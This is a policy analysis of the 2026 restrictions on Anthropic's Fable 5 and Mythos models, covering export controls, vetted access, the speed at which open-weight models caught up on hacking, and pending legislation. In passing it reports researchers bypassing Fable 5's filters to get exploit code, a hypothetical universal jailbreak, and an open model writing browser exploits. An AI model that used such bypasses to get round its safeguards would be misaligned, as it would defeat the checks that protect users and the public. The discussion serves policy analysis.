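Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not immediately check users' nationality, so it cut off all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

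Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. The satellite tier system exempts companies from limited-operations directives on similar grounds, when foreign rivals sell much the same thing, but Anthropic had no such rule to rely on.

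The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

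The order was a legal command, but it also gave later requests more weight. Anthropic promised to let officials test major new models and their filters before release. This resembles the NSA's prepublication review of cipher papers, except that Anthropic had just withdrawn a product on government orders. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the government on expanding Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. In April the company had announced the first Glasswing partners as its own choice, but by July officials had a say in choosing additional partners.

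### Vetted users and redacted evidence

Access for vetted users grew during the year. Anthropic said in June that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 6 October it expanded its verification programme to three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos in the versions of 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

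OpenAI had started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Users who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. Google made a smaller attempt in April 2025, offering Sec-Gemini, an experimental security model, to selected organisations for research.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also began by giving its GLM-5.3 model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August. By 16 October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The restriction therefore seems to have lasted about nine weeks at most, and Z.ai can no longer withdraw the model.

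Anthropic also withheld information about its research. On 5 November METR, an independent evaluator, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This arrangement resembles the selective sharing that officials failed to set up for the bird-flu papers, but it was easier because Anthropic had only one approved reader. Everyone else has to trust METR's estimate without seeing most of the best evidence for it, and has to trust Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which also protected its commercial lead.

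### How much time the April restriction could buy

A restriction on a closed model protects software until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most because their developers cannot filter or monitor their use. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on hacking tests. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted on 7 April 2026, open-weight models would match it on such tests between 7 October and 7 November 2026.

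That estimate assumes that open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, even after a sudden jump. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached its level in November 2026. If open models trail the trend by six to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview in May or June 2027. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

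| Lead of Mythos Preview over the trend | Lag of open-weight models | Time bought | An open model matches it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 4 months, the low end of AISI's range | 4 months | 7 August 2026 |
| Ignored | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 7 January 2027 |
| 7 months | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | 7 May to 7 June 2027 |
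| 13 months | 7 months | 20 months | 7 December 2027 |

The four-month figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models that the institute tested in the summer of 2026. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks, and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April 2026, so the first row is probably too pessimistic.

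Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests of various abilities, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions and four to six months behind on tests with public ones. The same correction would raise Epoch AI's figure for the lag in hacking to nearly a year. However, AISI uses its own tests and still found a gap of seven months or less, so the correction may not apply to hacking.

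The October result does not prove that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from Epoch AI's publication gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But counting back from when GLM-5.3 appeared gives January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker at writing exploits.

Later that month researchers at Epoch AI reported a more practical test. They used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could study them to find flaws still present in users' browsers. Whatever protection the April restriction gave against attacks of this kind had ended within seven months. Open-weight developers also knew from Anthropic's announcement that such skills were attainable.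 For both reasons, an estimate of six to nine months seems more reasonable than one of thirteen.

Even the six-month estimate holds only if nobody stole the weights and the filters on Fable 5 and its closed rivals worked. An attacker with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have had the model on 9 June, after nine weeks. The estimate also depends on defenders having used the time, because a restriction has no lasting benefit if the flaws remain when it ends.

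### How far the comparison with the earlier cases holds

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and his colleague Allan Dafoe had proposed judging such cases by whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. That depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and could use it, and on whether defenders can find a remedy and spread it easily. The two warned AI researchers against adopting the habits of computer security without adjustment. Security experts often publish flaws so that others will fix them, but the public's readiness to believe a faked video can't be fixed with a software update. Of the abilities AI models have, hacking fits the computer security approach best, because patches can remedy most of the harm it does.

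In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues later replied that critics of open-weight models should count only the marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools. They found that research had seldom measured it. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same idea in its first criterion, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond widely available tools.

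Few companies can build the best models, as few could draw a live traffic map. In April Anthropic could act alone because nobody else had a model as good at writing exploits. But a rival can build a comparable model with enough money, chips and time, whereas it cannot easily acquire the millions of users whose phones a traffic map depends on. Anthropic's position was therefore closer to that of the Columbia physicists in 1939, who knew that another laboratory could soon get the same result. A single developer can end everyone else's restraint by publishing its weights.

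Substitutes for a closed model therefore arrive late, whereas Airbus was selling satellite images of Iran from the first day of Planet's delay. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made the restriction pointless. He was probably right about finding flaws, which earlier models did well, but premature about exploiting them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

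By August the gap looked smaller. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on a test called CyberGym, but that result is weak evidence because Epoch AI had already judged the test too easy to show which of the best models was stronger. GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a harder test of writing exploits.

A picture of parked aircraft loses its value when the aircraft leave, but a model's hacking skill stays useful against any old software that nobody has updated. Its value to an attacker falls only as defenders repair their systems, so the benefit of a delay depends on how many defenders can use the time to make repairs. This was a reason to widen Glasswing quickly, even though each new member made a leak more likely.

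The main difference between closed models and satellite pictures is that developers can withdraw the models. On 12 June Anthropic switched off two models within hours, although it had deployed one of them, Fable 5, to hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawal does not undo what users have already done, and a hacker keeps any exploit the model has written. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards or ban a user. The safeguards that remain are often easy to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

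The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, which Planet could not do after selling a picture. But misuse is harder for the developer to recognize than it was for SpaceX, because a terminal's speed is better evidence of its purpose than the text of a request is. Anthropic described the technique behind the June order as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and a defender would send the same request. Attackers can avoid being watched by running an open-weight model themselves. In August researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

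The last difference is that Washington buys a large share of Planet's pictures, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and the public, so officials have less leverage over it. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it had a contract worth up to $200 million. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Officials got quicker results from the June order, which restricted who could be a customer, than from this attempt to expand what one customer could do with the models.

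Access controls also burden outside researchers, as limits on satellite images do. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager argued in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) that hosted services often give researchers too little access to study a model properly, and that developers should offer them deeper access. Vetting researchers can solve this only if developers are willing to give access to their critics.

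### What law would replace

American developers still make most decisions about access themselves. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to change this, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

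The proposals differ in how much they would let the company decide. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the early testing that Anthropic now offers would become a condition of sale. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company could still choose its users but would pay more for a bad choice. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the April restriction is likely to last.

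Anthropic asked for something of this kind in its June statement. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, and that the order it had just received did not meet that standard. A power to block releases would not require a company to release a model, so Anthropic could probably have limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners under any of the three proposals. The regulator could stop an American company from publishing its model weights, but not a Chinese one.

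China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order of June did almost the reverse, barring foreigners from using a model on Anthropic's servers. Under the Chinese draft, companies would need the state's permission for some exports that they now decide on alone.

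The draft matters for American restrictions mainly because it would put open-source releases under simplified licensing. If officials used those licences to slow new releases, each American restriction would delay attackers for longer, because they would have to wait longer for a substitute. However, the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and the draft exempts anything already public, so it would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation.
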